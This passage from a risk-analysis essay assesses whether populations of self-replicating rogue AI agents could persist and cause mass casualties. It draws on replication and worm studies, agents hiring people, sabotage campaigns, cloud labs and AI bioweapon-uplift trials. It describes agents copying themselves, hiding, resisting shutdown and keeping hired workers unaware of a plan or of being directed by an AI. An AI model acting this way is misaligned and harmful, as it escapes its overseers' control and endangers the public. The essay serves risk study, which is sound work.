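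He thought such a population would be practically impossible to remove. Copies of the original model would already be circulating on file-sharing networks, agents could lie dormant on local computers, and a single survivor could start the spread again. Even shutting down the internet would not eliminate them, and because the world's logistics depend on it, a long shutdown would starve cities.

Segerie put the probability of "an irreversible process and a gradual loss of control" at 60% if AI reaches full adaptation, including the ability to hide successfully and resist shutdown. He gave no probability that AI would get that far, and his guess at the timing ranged from six months to five years. The 60% is an estimate for loss of control, not for mass death. In the essay, he asked himself whether he expected to die because of such agents and answered that he did not, at least not right away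 and not from the first ones. The next generation seemed "terrifying" to him, but he expected loss of control to come long before any deaths.

With the research that has appeared since, his argument can be extended into a stronger case:

1. Once rogue agents run in enough places, no single action ends the population, and any survivors can rebuild it.
2. A surviving population improves. Its members pass on what works, the versions best at spreading become common, and the agents can switch to better open-weight models.
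3. The ability needed to kill a great many people is a fixed level, or one that rises slowly, so agents can reach it while still behind the frontier.
4. Some agents will aim at such harm, or at something that brings it about.
5. They will make many attempts, which will not all fail for the same reason.
6. Defenders have to stop every attempt, everywhere, for as long as the population lasts.

Conclusion: unless people remove the population, or make mass killing harder faster than sub-frontier models improve, it will probably cause a catastrophe eventually.

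Segerie argued that the population would grow into something much stronger. If he is right, the agents that eventually kill people may no longer be weak, so his argument alone doesn't show that sub-frontier agents could do great harm.

### How a population could grow stronger

Segerie took the phrase "natural selection favors AI over humans" from Hendrycks (2023), *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, which argued that selection operates on any systems that compete and vary, and that it tends to favour selfish ones. Hendrycks was mainly concerned with agents that companies and armies deploy under competitive pressure. He thought humanity could lose control if such agents became more intelligent than people, so he too was arguing about strong agents. Ngo called the selection argument fairly weak.

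Selection occurs when copies inherit traits that vary and affect how well the copies survive or spread. Small differences are enough. Suppose most agents double in number every eight days and one variant doubles every seven. While both keep growing at these rates, the ratio of the variant to the rest doubles every 56 days (1/7 − 1/8 = 1/56), so a variant that starts as one agent in a thousand will outnumber all the others after about 18 months. This can happen without anyone planning or noticing it, but only if copies reliably inherit the advantage and defenders don't find a countermeasure in the meantime.

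*Evolvable AI*, an April 2026 paper by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people decide which systems reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which the environment decides. A rogue population would fit the ecosystem scenario. It could also evolve faster than living things do. According to a release on the paper from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a Hungarian institute, evolving AI could inherit traits acquired during use and improve itself by design, without waiting for useful random mutations. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* adds that an AI system might incorporate code it finds elsewhere, much as bacteria pick up antibiotic resistance from other lineages. Anthropic's experiment with notes is a small example of copies inheriting what earlier copies had learned, although it did not test selection.

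However, selection would favour agents that survive and spread, not necessarily agents that kill. Segerie cites a simulation in which digital organisms "played dead" to avoid elimination, and rogue agents might likewise become better at escaping notice. A mass killing would attract attention, since governments would hunt the culprits much harder than they hunt fraudsters. Selection may produce agents that care little about people, as Hendrycks expects, but it could also make conspicuous attacks rarer.

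The philosopher Maarten Boudry agrees that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a serious threat, but thinks Müller, Steels and Szathmáry overstate how close it is. Their *Reply to Boudry* (2026) appeals to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. This is a reason to prepare, but it isn't evidence about how soon the threat will arise. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but want measurable thresholds, so that regulators can tell when a deployed system has become evolvable enough to need controls. Without such thresholds, it will be hard to tell whether a real population has begun to evolve dangerously.

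### Text files that outlast the model

A rogue agent does not need its own copy of a language model. OpenClaw is a free, open-source program that turns a language model into an agent, and the model can be a commercial service that the agent calls over the internet. A few text files, about 50 kilobytes in total, hold the instructions and personality that distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another. *Personality Self-Replicators*, a 2026 post, describes what could happen if such agents copied these files to new servers and started new agents from them without human supervision. The files are less than a millionth the size of a large model's parameters and take about a second to upload.

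A population of rogue agents can persist through its text files and whatever accounts and money the agents have, even if the model they run on is replaced. A variation can be as small as a line that an agent adds to its own files. Agents that had survived for two years on one model could move to a better one without having to improve the model themselves.

However, the company that serves the model could cut the agents off. The post's author thought that only the most sophisticated models could yet sustain a long-running agent, which gives a few companies a powerful way to stop them. That would change as open-weight models improved. Selection on the text files also can't raise an agent's abilities beyond what its current model allows.

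The author expected these agents to appear sooner than ones that carry their own parameters but to do less harm, with scams, phishing, spam and wasted computing power the likely results. The post treats computer viruses as the closest comparison and concludes that such agents are less likely to be a source of "truly catastrophic risk". It therefore supports the view that weak agents could be hard to remove, but gives little support to the view that they could kill on a large scale.

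### Why no single switch would end the population

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), Palisade's paper on its copying test, concludes that there is "no single off switch" once an agent leaves its original infrastructure and starts replicating. Each copy in the test could run without the others. Guan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about their worm, which had no central point that a defender could take offline. Because it ran an open-weight model on captured machines, even perfect controls at the AI companies would not have stopped it. According to NDTV's *Could AI Infect Your Smart TV?*, Zhou and Freeman want people to make it harder for replicators to spread and to prepare for a world where "they are here to stay".

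The worm took about five days to reach half of its test network. Guan and colleagues point out that this gives defenders more time than a conventional worm would. But Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for a company to detect an intrusion, so a typical company might not notice a worm spreading at that pace until most of the damage was done. The comparison is rough because real intruders often try to hide, and the worm did not.

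None of these studies tested whether a population could survive a determined effort to remove it. The worm's network had no antivirus software or active firewall, and every machine in it had at least one known weakness. Palisade gave its agents the addresses of easy targets. Air and colleagues think that finding vulnerable machines with suitable processors would probably be the main obstacle outside the laboratory.

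Past efforts to remove malware give some idea of what removing a rogue population might involve. In 2021, agencies from eight countries seized servers and made arrests to take down Emotet, a large malware operation. Within a year it was spreading again. People brought Emotet back, whereas a rogue population would have to recover by itself. Still, defenders who can't shut down the whole population at once can quarantine infected machines, block payments and close accounts. Together these measures might keep a population small for years without eliminating it.

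### Danger as a level of ability

The argument that weak agents could be dangerous starts from the fact that "sub-frontier" describes only how an agent ranks against others. Whether an agent can carry out a particular attack depends on its own ability and the difficulty of the attack. A 1945 atomic bomb would still destroy a city, even though it is primitive by modern standards.

In Palisade's copying test, for example, the small Qwen model succeeded in 16 of 48 runs, compared with 2 of 36 for Claude Opus 4, a leading commercial model released in May 2025, and none of 47 for GPT-5, released that August. These counts exclude refusals. The small model was still well behind Claude Opus 4.6, the best in the test, but its own success rate doesn't depend on that gap. The comparison is imperfect because the commercial models used different agent software and had to install a larger model.

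When nobody is working against the agent, as in solving a technical problem, the task is equally hard whether or not other people have better AI, so open-weight models only have to reach a fixed level of ability. Hiding a purchase from investigators or breaking into a defended system becomes harder as the opponent's AI improves, so the agent's ability relative to its opponent also matters. Most plans to kill many people would involve both kinds of task. The argument therefore applies better to attacks that an agent could largely prepare unnoticed than to those that require a long contest with alert defenders.

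The agents also have an advantage because they need only one success, while defenders must protect every vulnerable place for as long as the population lasts. This advantage is limited because an attack has to succeed at every necessary stage, so a defender can stop it by reliably blocking one of them.

Few authors appear to have argued directly that agents could cause a catastrophe while still weak. Müller and colleagues come closest, in a line Boudry quotes in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), where they say evolvable AI "might pose risks long before it would evolve to that point", meaning human-level intelligence. But an AI below human level could still be the best of its day, so this is a slightly different claim. They also think evolving AI could eventually replace or dominate humans, but it would have to grow stronger first. In the 2024 exchange over Segerie's essay,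 one participant doubted that self-copying agents would lead to a complete loss of control but thought they could wreck the banking system and compromise almost every connected device. That would be a disaster caused by fairly weak agents, though the participant did not estimate the death toll.

### Premises that still need evidence

The first missing piece is how many attempts rogue agents would make. In the discussion of *AI 2027 Rogue Replication Timeline*, a fictional scenario about a persistent population of rogue agents, one participant put the limit on the population at "a few million instances at most", because a model of roughly human ability would need too much hardware. Even a few million agents might never attempt mass killing if they were all busy earning money and avoiding deletion. An attempt would also need resources that most of them would lack.

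For many unlikely attempts to add up to a likely catastrophe, they would also have to be fairly independent. If every copy uses the same model, a step that one copy can't complete may stop all of them (a common-cause failure). In the worm experiment, 44% of the agent's attempts to take over a machine succeeded. Most of the failures came from mistakes in carrying out a reasonable plan, and a fresh copy sometimes succeeded where an earlier one had failed. But the spread slowed as the remaining machines became harder to enter. Repetition helps with careless errors much more than with an obstacle that no copy can overcome, so how much repeated attempts raise the chance of a catastrophe depends on which kind of failure is more common.

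Finally, some agents must want the harm or pursue a goal that leads to it. Air and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations, even as models' measured ability to replicate rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. Other researchers have gotten models to try to copy themselves, usually in situations set up to encourage it. None of this is evidence that models want to kill people, but a person could give them that goal. People may also release agents with no harmful purpose. *Personality Self-Replicators* mentions a project called Automaton, whose creator apparently liked the idea of self-replicating agents loose in the world.

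## How software agents get physical work done

Most ways of killing a thousand people involve physical work. Somebody has to obtain materials, handle them safely, run equipment and take the result to where the victims are. A language model can write instructions for all of this but can't physically carry them out. Attacks on the computers that control power or water are the main exception, since an agent can reach those over a network.

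An agent could try to get physical work done by hiring or deceiving people, buying services from companies, or operating robots.

### Agents that hire people

RentAHuman, a website that opened in 2026, lets AI agents post tasks, choose workers and pay them. The jobs include making deliveries, taking photos and attending events, according to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) reports that more than 776,000 people had signed up by July, by the platform's own count.

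Sign-ups are a poor measure of how much work gets done. Landes's *Rent-a-Human* reports that the site early on claimed more than 70,000 registered people, but researchers found only 83 visible profiles. A $40 errand to pick up a parcel attracted 30 applicants and still went undone. The founder's profile at Y Combinator, a startup investor, lists 500,000 users and $20,000 in monthly revenue within two weeks, or four cents per user. Platform revenue isn't the same as workers' wages, but such low revenue hardly suggests a busy labour market. There seems to be no reliable public count of completed jobs.

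Andon Labs, a startup that tests how AI agents behave in real businesses, provides better evidence. In April 2026 it opened a shop in San Francisco and put an agent called Luna in charge, with $100,000 and instructions to make a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna chose the products, prices, opening hours and decor, blooloop reports. Luna also advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and hired two full-time workers. Another Andon Labs agent recruited staff for a café in a similar way, according to Fortune (2026).

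Agents can therefore already find and select workers for simple jobs. In the shop, these jobs included restocking shelves and greeting customers (Axios, *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to*, 2026). PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* identifies Luna's main model as Claude Sonnet 4.6. Newer models have since overtaken it, so this kind of hiring does not require a frontier model.

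Luna was not a very good manager. It failed to schedule anyone for the shop's opening day and had to call an employee in at the last minute, according to SFist (2026). It also placed large, unnecessary orders and, while working through a website's list of countries, tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan. Mistakes like these do little harm in a shop, but in a secret or hazardous project they could injure a worker or expose the plan.

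Luna also relied on a company, Andon Labs. Its founders signed the lease and helped with permits, and the company legally employs and pays the workers. As JURIST points out, no legal system recognises an AI agent as a person who can hire someone. A rogue agent would have no company to sign contracts, run a payroll or sort out problems.

An agent might not have to reveal that it is an AI, though. Luna did not tell the two applicants in their interviews that their only boss would be an AI. An agent could probably direct at least some people who believed they were working for a human.

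### Saboteurs who take orders online

Shop work is lawful, so these experiments don't show what people would do for an unseen employer who wanted to cause harm. The closest human comparison is the sabotage campaign that Western officials say Russia has run in Europe since 2022. Many of those who carried it out were "disposable agents", whom handlers recruited online for one or a few jobs. The Kremlin has denied running such a campaign.

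Russian handlers can find people willing to break the law for someone they have never met. *More of the Same. Russia's Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026), a study from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, counts 151 incidents between February 2022 and February 2026 and identifies 172 perpetrators. About 95% had no formal tie to Russian intelligence, and nearly all took part at least partly for money. Reported acts of arson and serious sabotage rose from 12 in 2023 to 34 in 2024, according to the radio station Fosse 107.

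The work was often poor. Many incidents were minor, such as putting up stickers or painting graffiti, and some of the more ambitious attacks failed. In September 2024, for example, a network tried twice to set fire to a Lithuanian manufacturer of military equipment. It needed six people: two for each attempt, an intermediary in Spain, and someone to assess the damage because the handlers couldn't see the results for themselves. The second pair failed to set the equipment alight.

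Handlers also recruited through people connected with Wagner, a Russian mercenary group. According to Novinite's *Wagner Operatives Recruited to Carry Out Sabotage Across Europe*, this let them run more operations cheaply but made the operations less competent and less secret. In May 2026, Poland's Internal Security Agency reported that Russia was moving away from cheap, one-time recruits and towards professionals with links to organised crime (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The article does not include Russia's reasons, but disappointing results are a likely one.

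Some attacks did succeed. *Responding to Russian Sabotage Financing*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, lists a fire at a large Warsaw shopping centre among the successes. In November 2025, three men blew up railway tracks in eastern Poland, and a train narrowly missed the damaged section. ICCT reports that one of the men had a longer-standing relationship with Russian intelligence, so at least one of the three was not a casual recruit.

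Nobody seems to know what share of the saboteurs the authorities have caught. ICCT often learns of an incident only after an investigation ends, so its data probably overrepresent solved cases. German authorities recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025 and rarely identified the perpetrators. But European security services say they have prevented more attacks than have succeeded, according to Novinite, and RUSI reports that the Polish authorities disrupted many arson attempts beforehand. These services have an interest in appearing effective, but the prosecutions are documented. Lithuania and Poland charged at least 20 people over a single incendiary-parcel plot, according to The Moscow Times (2026). This evidence suggests that small, simple acts often go unsolved, while a plot with many participants is more likely to end in mass arrests.

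None of these attacks came close to killing a thousand people, but that may partly have been the sponsor's choice. A state has to consider retaliation, and this one did not need high death tolls. In RUSI's *Russia’s ‘disposable’ saboteurs spread chaos across Europe* (2026), the illicit-finance expert Kinga Redlowska says that even failed attacks create fear and use up security resources. A rogue agent trying to kill many people would get much less from a failed attack.

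A rogue agent would also lack the money, experience and safe territory that a state's handlers have, but it could correspond with far more people at once, and police could not arrest it. The campaign is good evidence that someone giving orders online can cause frequent, mostly minor damage, but much weaker evidence that remote orders would be enough for a long and technically difficult project.

### Laboratories for hire

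An agent could avoid managing workers itself by paying a company that already has staff and equipment, such as a contract laboratory, which does experiments for outside customers. Cloud laboratories are more automated. OpenAI defines one as "an automated wet lab run remotely through software", where a wet lab handles real liquids and biological samples rather than simulations. SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, warned that cloud laboratories pose a challenge for export controls intended to limit the spread of chemical and biological weapons.

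The largest published test of a language model directing such a laboratory comes from OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company in Boston. Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, describe how they connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to Ginkgo's cloud laboratory. The task was to make a harmless fluorescent protein more cheaply, using an extract from broken-up bacteria in place of living cells. The test ran in a loop:

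1. GPT-5 designed a batch of experiments, each a different mixture of ingredients.
2. A checking program rejected designs that broke the rules or that the laboratory couldn't carry out.
3. Ginkgo's software converted the remaining designs into instructions, and the machines mixed and incubated the samples.
4. The machines measured how much protein each mixture had produced and returned the results to GPT-5, which used them to design the next batch.

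The team completed six rounds in six months. It ran more than 580 plates (trays of small wells), 480 of them in the six main rounds, and tested about 36,000 mixtures in total. The best mixture produced the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698. Only two of the 480 plates had fundamental design flaws, although the team had GPT-5 generate twice as many designs as it needed because some failed the checks.

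Smith and colleagues say that people's involvement in the experiments was mostly limited to preparing, loading and unloading materials. This describes the routine work well, but people contributed much more to the project as a whole. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the protocols that ran the machines. When early results varied too much between identical samples, they changed the ingredient solutions and tested them by hand. They also bought extra ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested and improved the bacterial extract. People also chose the problem and set the limits of the search, as Ginkgo's co-founder Reshma Shetty told Buntz (2026) in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*.

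It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the model. Performance jumped in the fourth round, when the team gave GPT-5 internet access, data analysis tools and the paper describing the record it was trying to beat, but Ginkgo had also improved the materials just before that round. Michael Jewett, whose laboratory held the record, called the winning recipe "broadly similar" to his own. However, GPT-5 had proposed one of the most important savings in Jewett's recipe before the team gave it his paper.

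Other automated laboratories have needed similar help:

- AutoDNA, a system from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, turns ordinary-language requests into experiments. People built and configured the laboratory, prepared and restocked its supplies, fixed some equipment failures and interpreted some results, according to Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*. Its demonstrations covered only DNA and related molecules, with no work on cells or animals.
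- Google's prototype keeps a digital copy of the workbench and checks each step for problems such as collisions before a robot carries it out. Researchers still review the designs and supervise the robots, as 张 (2026), in *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试*, reports. In one test, the system thought it had found a better molecule, but a control experiment showed that the molecule did not recognise its target.
- At Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, a system generated 1,933 hypotheses about yeast and tested some of them with robots. People still did some of the physical work and set the limits of the research, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments*.

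Turner observes that AutoDNA still relies on human expertise, even when the person requesting an experiment doesn't supply it. A rogue agent that used such a laboratory would need less practical skill, but it would depend on another company's trained staff, who could notice something wrong with the order or the materials and refuse to continue. Suppliers may also screen orders for dangerous DNA.

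The model is probably no longer the main obstacle to work like Ginkgo's. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and open-weight models are months behind the best closed ones, so a sub-frontier agent in late 2026 may well be able to design similar experiments. The agent would still need access to a laboratory that people are willing to build, supply and repair. None of these projects involved dangerous material, and none tested whether an agent could get such help without its hosts knowing.

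### Robots

If robots could do general physical work reliably, much of this bottleneck would disappear, because a robot would not refuse an order or call the police.

Laboratory robots are still a long way from doing all the physical work a person can do in a lab. In Ginkgo's system, each cart holds one instrument, and robotic arms and a track move standard plates between the carts. The system is fast and precise because every container has a known shape and every task happens in a fixed place. It can't go to a storeroom, open an unfamiliar package or clean up an unexpected spill.

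General-purpose robots, including humanoid ones, could in principle do these things, and they are no longer prohibitively expensive. In July 2025, the Chinese company Unitree announced a humanoid robot for $5,900. Three months later, 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 home robot, and planned to have human operators guide it remotely through chores it had not learned. An agent that can afford a robot may therefore still be unable to do skilled work with it.

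These robots may have improved quickly since then, but the automated laboratories of 2026 still needed people to restock supplies and deal with breakdowns, even though their developers had money, technical staff and good reasons to automate. A rogue agent with a hijacked household robot would be unlikely to do better, and it would also need somewhere to keep the robot and someone to repair it. No public demonstration appears to show a general-purpose robot completing a long, unfamiliar laboratory procedure without help.

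### Why each additional person matters

For now, most physical plans need people, either recruited directly or employed by a company. Any of them might refuse, do the job badly or tell someone else. Companies also have managers and keep records, and the law sometimes requires them to check their customers.

Suppose a plan needs *n* people, and each one has a probability *p* of doing the job and staying silent. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all of them do so is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *pⁿ*. For ten people at 80% each, that is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. The result depends heavily on both numbers:

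| Chance that each person complies and stays silent | Three people needed | Ten people needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 51% | 11% |
| 90% | 73% | 35% |
| 95% | 86% | 60% |
| 99% | 97% | 90% |

The 80% is an illustration, since nobody has measured how often people would comply with a rogue agent. The number of people needed is also uncertain, though ICCT found that roughly 90% of the European saboteurs acted with at least one other person, often in larger groups. If people tend to make the same decision, for example because they all find the same story believable, the chance that everyone complies is higher than the table shows.

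The calculation also treats every failure as final. Someone who quietly drops out damages the plan much less than someone who goes to the police, because the agent can look for someone else. Suppose that, of the 20% who fail, three quarters drop out and one quarter report the plan. If the agent keeps replacing the dropouts, the chance of filling each job before someone reports the plan is 0.80 ÷ 0.85, or about 94%. For ten jobs, the overall chance rises from 11% to about 55%.

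This is still optimistic for the agent, since it assumes that dropouts never talk later and replacements are always available. But it shows that the number of people involved matters less than how many would become suspicious enough to report what they saw.

### People who don't know the purpose

An agent need not tell people what they are working on, and someone who collects an ordinary parcel has nothing to report. If ten people each saw only a harmless errand and complied 98% of the time, all ten would comply about 82% of the time.

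The European cases support this only in part, because it is easier to hide an employer's identity than the nature of an act. Some of the recruits had no idea they were working for Moscow, but a person who sets fire to a warehouse knows it is a crime. In one case, handlers offered a bounty for an attack on a house and lied about who lived there. The people they approached would have been misled about the victims, but they would still have known they were being asked to commit violence.

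Some work is also harder to do well when workers don't know its purpose. A courier doesn't need to know why a parcel matters, but a technician usually has to know what a material is to handle it safely and notice when something has gone wrong. If none of the workers know the aim, they can't correct a mistake in the plan, so the agent has to detect it through cameras, messages and test results. Luna's trouble with staff schedules and unneeded orders suggests this would be difficult even in a simple business.

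People who noticed nothing at the time can still become witnesses. After a failed attempt, investigators could question them and examine company records, which might expose the agent's accounts or make its next attempt harder. Repeating the same approach would be riskier, though the investigation would not necessarily end a rogue population.

A willing human partner who knew the purpose would remove much more of the bottleneck. Such a person could rent premises, buy equipment, do some of the work and recognise when a step had failed. The agent would no longer have to assemble ten people who each understood only a small part of the plan. It would still have to find someone who shared its aim and was not an informant, and that person might lack the necessary skill, which is particularly demanding for biological weapons.

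## Biological attacks

Most weapons kill roughly in proportion to how much of them an attacker can make and deliver. But the victims of a contagious disease spread it to others, so one small successful attack could become a catastrophe. This is why biological attacks dominate the debate about AI and mass death, even though they have killed very few people so far.

Epidemiologists describe how a disease spreads with a reproduction number, *R*, the average number of people each infected person infects. When *R* is below 1, an outbreak that starts with *N* people dies out after about *N* ÷ (1 − *R*) infections in total. Ten initial cases at an *R* of 0.8 would lead to about 50 infections. When *R* is above 1, each round of infections is larger than the one before. If an attacker caused ten initial cases at an *R* of 1.5 and did nothing more, there would be about 33,000 new infections in the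 twentieth round alone, assuming nobody became immune or changed their behaviour. In reality people do both, and governments intervene, which slows the spread.

Biological attacks with non-contagious agents have killed few people. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, cites a count of nine deaths from biological terrorism between 1970 and 2019, five of them from the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States. He calculates that non-contagious attacks would have to happen more than ten times a year, and kill more than 100 people each time, to reach 1,000 expected deaths a year. By contrast, raising the annual chance of an epidemic that kills 300,000 people by half a percentage point would add 1,500 expected deaths a year. Righetti makes one exception, for a very large attack with a non-contagious agent, but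 thinks it is plausible only for groups with considerable resources.

In a 2026 Institute for Security and Technology survey of more than 100 national security specialists, 70% thought that AI already meaningfully increased the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or would within two to three years. They worried mainly about a pandemic rather than a chemical attack (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026, *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*). The 70% figure doesn't measure how much they thought the risk had risen or would rise.

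### Where past attempts failed

A biological attacker has to plan the attack, acquire materials, produce the agent and release it. Past attackers have failed at different stages. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that later used a chemical weapon, failed repeatedly at production. In 2018, police in Cologne arrested a man who had produced a toxin but not yet used it. A religious commune in Oregon released its agent in 1984 and made 751 people ill, but nobody died.

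The FBI concluded that the 2001 letters came from Bruce Ivins, an experienced scientist at a US Army laboratory, who died before he could stand trial. If that is right, the deadliest of these attacks came from someone who already had the training and equipment that the other attackers lacked.

None of these attackers released a disease that could spread widely from person to person. There are too few cases to estimate how often attackers fail at each stage, and many plots probably ended before anyone noticed them. Experts told Righetti that no single step currently blocks every attempt, and that removing one obstacle would not make every attempt succeed. He rates both identifying a virus that would spread and doing the laboratory work as hard for a lone attacker who wants to start an epidemic. Most of the evidence on how much AI helps concerns the laboratory work.

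### Novices in a real laboratory

The best evidence comes from a randomised trial that Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran between June and August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on the trial, in which 153 people with very little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on five tasks. Together, the tasks modelled building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a type of virus that is not known to cause disease.

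Half of the participants could use the internet but no AI. The other half also had the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) switched off. Everyone worked in a fully equipped laboratory and received safety training, but nobody gave them instructions for the tasks or answered technical questions.

The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference of one person is too small to indicate much about which group was better. Very few novices in either group completed the tasks, even with a stocked laboratory and no need to hide their work.

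Results on the individual tasks were more favourable to AI. People with models did better on four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of people without models, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Those with models also succeeded at this task about six days earlier. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

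After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all five tasks. They estimated that AI would make a novice about 1.4 times as likely to complete a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes no effect and even a lower chance of success, but it makes a very large increase unlikely, at least for these models and users.

The trial was less informative than its size suggests because so few people completed the central tasks. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of people without AI and 40.4% of those with it to do so. At the lower completion rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The result therefore rules out the large improvement that the researchers had planned to detect, but not a moderate one.

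### Tests on paper and on computers

AI has a much larger effect on tasks that don't involve physical lab work. The Virology Capabilities Test consists of questions about solving practical problems in virology experiments. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions that matched their specialities. The model outscored 94% of the experts.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested whether novices could use that knowledge. Ten people without a scientific background answered written questions, alternating between working with and without models. Another 47 people, with scientific training and programming experience, did longer tasks on a computer, usually one each. Some of these tasks took up to 13 hours.

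Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without models to just over 17% with them, a roughly 3.4-fold increase. The headline figure of 4.16 times is an odds ratio. On the virology test, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without them, while experts who could use the internet scored 22.2%. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so these comparisons may favor the novices.

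Two other results matter for rogue agents. Models working alone often did better than novices using the same kinds of models, so the novices were often holding the models back. On one long virology task, models gave participants no clear advantage. The researchers suspect this is because AI would have helped mainly by finding the right information, and they had already given every participant the key scientific paper.

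### Why the two kinds of result differ

Both studies used models from about the same period, so better technology in one of them can't explain the gap. Tacit knowledge explains part of it. A novice can read that a sample must stay sterile and still contaminate it, or look at a dish of cells and not see that they are dying. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single AI model, probably because videos show how to move your hands.

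Another reason is that novices don't know what to ask or which answers to distrust. Experts write the questions in most biology tests, and a well-posed question contains much of the expertise that a beginner lacks. In the laboratory, novices had to come up with their own questions. Models often suggested incorrect materials for one of the central tasks, and novices had no easy way to notice. Novices with AI placed their first orders sooner than people without it, but they were no more likely to order the right materials.

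Errors also do more damage in laboratory work than on a test, where a wrong answer loses one mark. A mistake early in an experiment can waste the following week, and someone who gets most of the steps right may still end up with nothing.

Hong and colleagues think their participants may also have used the models poorly. Four in ten participants with AI access never uploaded a photograph of their work. But those who used AI more, or uploaded more images, did no better at growing cells, so it isn't clear that more practice with chatbots would have closed the gap.

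The trial probably overstates how far a real novice attacker would get, because the researchers supplied the laboratory, simplified some of the work and let participants do the tasks separately. It may also understate how much AI helps novices today, because models have improved a great deal since mid-2025.

### From test results to expected deaths

Suppose a future trial did show that AI helped many more novices. Righetti, who was also a senior author of the laboratory trial, has tried to work out how many deaths that would mean. He considers only epidemics that lone attackers cause deliberately, where a lone attacker is one person or a group of up to five without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. An epidemic here means a contagious disease that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. He multiplies six factors:

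1. how many people have the relevant education and enough money
2. the share of them who could make a known virus in a laboratory
3. the share of those who would also succeed outside ideal conditions, with the police and other obstacles in the way
4. the chance that such a person would try in a given year
5. the chance that a release grows into an epidemic
6. the number of deaths if it does.

He compares the present with a future in which AI has crossed two thresholds. For the first, a trial must find that AI enables an additional 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics to make an influenza virus within three months. For the other, AI must help such people write attack plans that a panel of security specialists rates as satisfactory. His central estimates for the factors that change are these:

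| | Doctorate in laboratory biology | Bachelor's degree in science or engineering | Everyone else |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a known virus, at present | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Could make one with AI past both thresholds | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| Would try in a given year, at present | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million |
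| Would try in a given year with AI past both thresholds | 0.3 per million | 0.06 per million | 0.02 per million |

In both cases he assumes a 20% chance that a release becomes an epidemic, and an average of 2.5 million deaths if it does. The annual chance of such an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.05%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The increase comes mostly from people with some scientific education but no laboratory career, because they outnumber laboratory biologists with doctorates by more than 100 to 1.

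Righetti's 90% range for expected deaths a year is 146 to 35,000 at present, and roughly 1,000 to 305,000 with AI past both thresholds. If AI could also help find a virus likely to cause an outbreak comparable to COVID-19, his central estimate rises to about 50,000 deaths a year.

The published estimate of 2,000 deaths a year is lower than the 3,750 implied by multiplying the central estimates, a 0.15% chance and 2.5 million deaths, because it is the median of many simulations in which the factors vary. The distribution has a long upper tail, so its mean is considerably higher than its median, perhaps around 8,000 deaths a year if the distribution is roughly log-normal. Someone deciding how much to spend on prevention would normally want the mean.

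The laboratory trial is close to the kind of test that the first threshold requires, though it was shorter and some of its tasks were easier. AI did not increase the success rate, but the upper end of the 95% interval for the main result would put the AI group's rate at about 17%, nearly 11 percentage points above the group without AI. So the trial provides no evidence that mid-2025 models had crossed the threshold, but it doesn't quite rule that out.

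### Where the reviewers disagreed

Six experts and five superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) reviewed Righetti's model and gave their own estimates. Their median estimates were close to his, at 2,000 expected deaths a year now and 8,000 with AI past both thresholds. But they had first read a draft containing his figures and reasons, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

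The individual answers varied much more, and in several cases two reviewers gave 90% ranges that didn't overlap. Some thought people with technical degrees were less likely to become radicalised because they tend to be better off, while others thought the opposite. One reviewer expected the experience of COVID-19 to put people off biological weapons. Another did not believe AI could solve a lone attacker's technical problems, and a third thought AI would have a stronger effect than most people expected.

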